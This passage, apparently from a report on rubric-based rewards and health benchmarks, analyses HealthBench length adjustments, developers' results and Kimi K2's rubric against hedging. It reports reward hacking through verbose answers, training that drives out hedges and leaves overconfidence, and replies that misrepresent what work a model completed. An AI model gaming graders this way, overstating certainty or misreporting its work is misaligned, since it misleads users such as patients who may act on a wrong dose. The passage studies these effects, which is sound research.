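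The main weakness, shared with length penalties in training, is that the adjustment deducts as much for useful text as for padding. In the headache example, the short answer has about 170 characters and the long one about 2,400. When the rubric did not list an unsafe dose as a fault, the long answer won by 0.76 to 0.72. At HealthBench's rate, the short answer would win by 0.83 to 0.74, so the adjustment would make up for the omission. But when the careless grader accepted the wrong dose, the long answer scored 1.00. It would still win after the adjustment, by 0.98 to 0.83, and a correct answer of the same length would lose just as many points.

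The straight line also gives odd results for extreme lengths. A blank page has a raw score of 0 on HealthBench Hard, but the formula would raise it to 15.7. NAVER's experiments included a model that scored below this. The team compared explicit aggregation (separate verdicts) with implicit aggregation (a single score). The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives these results after 200 training steps:

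| Reward | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| Implicit | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation scored higher before the length adjustment but much lower after it, because its answers were about twice as long. The formula implies that they averaged roughly 8,700 characters on HealthBench Hard. The adjustment is a line fitted to ordinary changes in verbosity and is probably a poor guide at that length, so the adjusted score of 3.82 doesn't mean the answers were worse than no answer. NAVER chose implicit aggregation for its final model, which suggests that the adjusted scores, or the length itself, mattered to the developers.

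### Comparing companies

NAVER's team also applied the adjustment to other companies' models, using GPT-5-mini as the grader and turning extended reasoning off. They trained KMed-31B from Gemma 4 31B.

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
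| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

With the adjustment, KMed-31B drops from first place to third on HealthBench Hard, and its gain over Gemma shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the adjustment and trails by 1.3 after it.

That reversal depends on the length penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, which OpenAI estimated from its own models. If Claude's extra text adds more points per character than theirs does, the penalty is too high for Claude. Judging by the scores, Claude's answers were about 2,350 characters longer than Sol's, so a penalty of 1.2 points per 500 characters would leave the two models level. It would be fairer to estimate the penalty separately for each company's models, or to instruct all of them to write answers of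 about the same length.

How a developer runs the benchmark can affect the score as much as the adjustment does. NAVER's setup gave GPT-5.6 Sol a raw score of 38.59 on HealthBench Hard, while OpenAI reported 31.1 for answers of nearly the same length. OpenAI published a HealthBench score of 67.2 for GPT-5 in a chart, but gave 63.1 in later documents, after updating its implementation. It also corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores for a misconfiguration nineteen days after publishing them. Scores from different documents are therefore a weak basis for choosing between models.

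Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, found that scores can also depend on how much of the conversation the system receives. They tested MDIA, a medical system of several AI agents built by their company, TietAI, on HealthBench Professional, where 115 of the 525 tasks include a follow-up message from the user. Passing the system the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised its score by 6.3 points with a GPT-5 grader. MDIA led ChatGPT for Clinicians, the OpenAI product they were trying to beat, by only 3.7 points, and they could not find out which method OpenAI had used.

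MDIA also shows how a developer can tailor answers to the adjusted score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco first compared scores by answer length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. They then capped answers at 3,000 characters and told the system to cut wordiness but keep doses, warning signs and other clinical content.

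| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4,383 | 2,789 |
| Score from GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 65.9 |

With the cap, the score rose when GPT-5.4 graded the answers and fell when Gemini did. (A footnote in the paper reports an increase with Gemini too, but it swaps the two scores.) Both changes are smaller than the sampling error of about 2.3 points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate for a single score. Still, the cap should have reduced the length penalty by 4.7 points. If both GPT-5.4 scores include the penalty, as the paper implies, the shorter answers scored about 3.6 points lower before it was applied. The system had apparently cut some content that the rubric rewarded, despite its instructions.

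### Errors and overconfidence in system cards

A length adjustment can't detect false claims, so developers also need tests of accuracy. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same effect in their trained policy. Errors per answer matter because a patient may act on one wrong dose even if the other claims are correct.

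OpenAI also measured concealed uncertainty for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and used another model to label the results. It forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer replies that misrepresent what work the model has completed. OpenAI did not correct these results for the number of comparisons it made. It also named overstated confidence as a typical minor fault in simulated coding work.

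Tests like these use realistic requests on a scale that few academic studies can match. But they compare finished models that may differ in data, size and training method, so they can't show whether rubric rewards made a model more or less confident.

### Kimi K2's rule against hedging

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has described how its own rubric might cause overconfidence. It released a model called Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the model graded its own answers to open-ended requests during training. It wrote several answers to each prompt, then compared them in pairs, guided by rubrics. The resulting ranking supplied the reward.

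The core criteria were clarity and relevance, fluent and engaging conversation, and an objective tone focused on the user's request. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, barred answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they were good answers. Human annotators wrote additional rubrics for particular kinds of task. The critic could weigh most of these criteria against its own judgment, so the method was closer to guided holistic grading than to adding up separate verdicts.

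The team also trained the critic on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgment would improve along with the policy. This training should help the critic recognise correct answers, but it doesn't change which qualities the rubric rewards.

In an appendix, the Kimi Team warns that the rubric may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. This is because the rules discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the criteria reward direct, decisive answers over cautious ones that weigh several views. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. The team suggests that later versions could treat uncertainty with more care.

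To illustrate the first cause, suppose that the critic gives 1 point for a correct paracetamol limit and takes off 0.2 for a hedge. If the policy assigns its figure a 95% probability of being correct, the expected score is 0.95 for stating it flatly and 0.75 for adding "I think". At 60%, the expected scores are 0.60 and 0.40. The flat statement scores 0.2 higher in both cases, so training removes the hedge from guesses as well as from facts. Readers can then no longer tell from the wording which figures the model gave a low probability.

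In this example, the preference for confident prose comes entirely from the choice of criteria. The critic has no such bias, and all its verdicts are correct, so this is a clear case of bias being relocated from the critic to the criteria. The preference may also be a side effect of a sensible rule against answers that praise themselves. If the rule broadly covers remarks by the model about its own answer, it can easily penalize "this answer may be wrong" along with "this answer meets all your requirements."

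The appendix lists overconfidence as a possible side effect but does not measure it. Testing for it would require training a second model without the rule and checking how often each model is right when it sounds sure.

A rubric can also reward a model for expressing uncertainty. One group of HealthBench conversations tests whether a model hedges appropriately, and another tests whether it asks for missing information. NAVER's team trained KMed-31B partly on answers that identify missing details and state their assumptions. The model's score on the hedging conversations in HealthBench Hard rose from 25.09 to 50.07, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*.

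Rewarding every hedge would be as crude as punishing every hedge. In the paracetamol example, the rubric could take off 0.2 only when the model hedges a correct figure, and 0.5 when it states a wrong one flatly. Hedging would then score better on average when the model's confidence in its figure was below about 71%, and a flat statement would score better above that. The grader would need the correct figure to apply this rule, so it would work best where the rubric's author can supply a reference answer.
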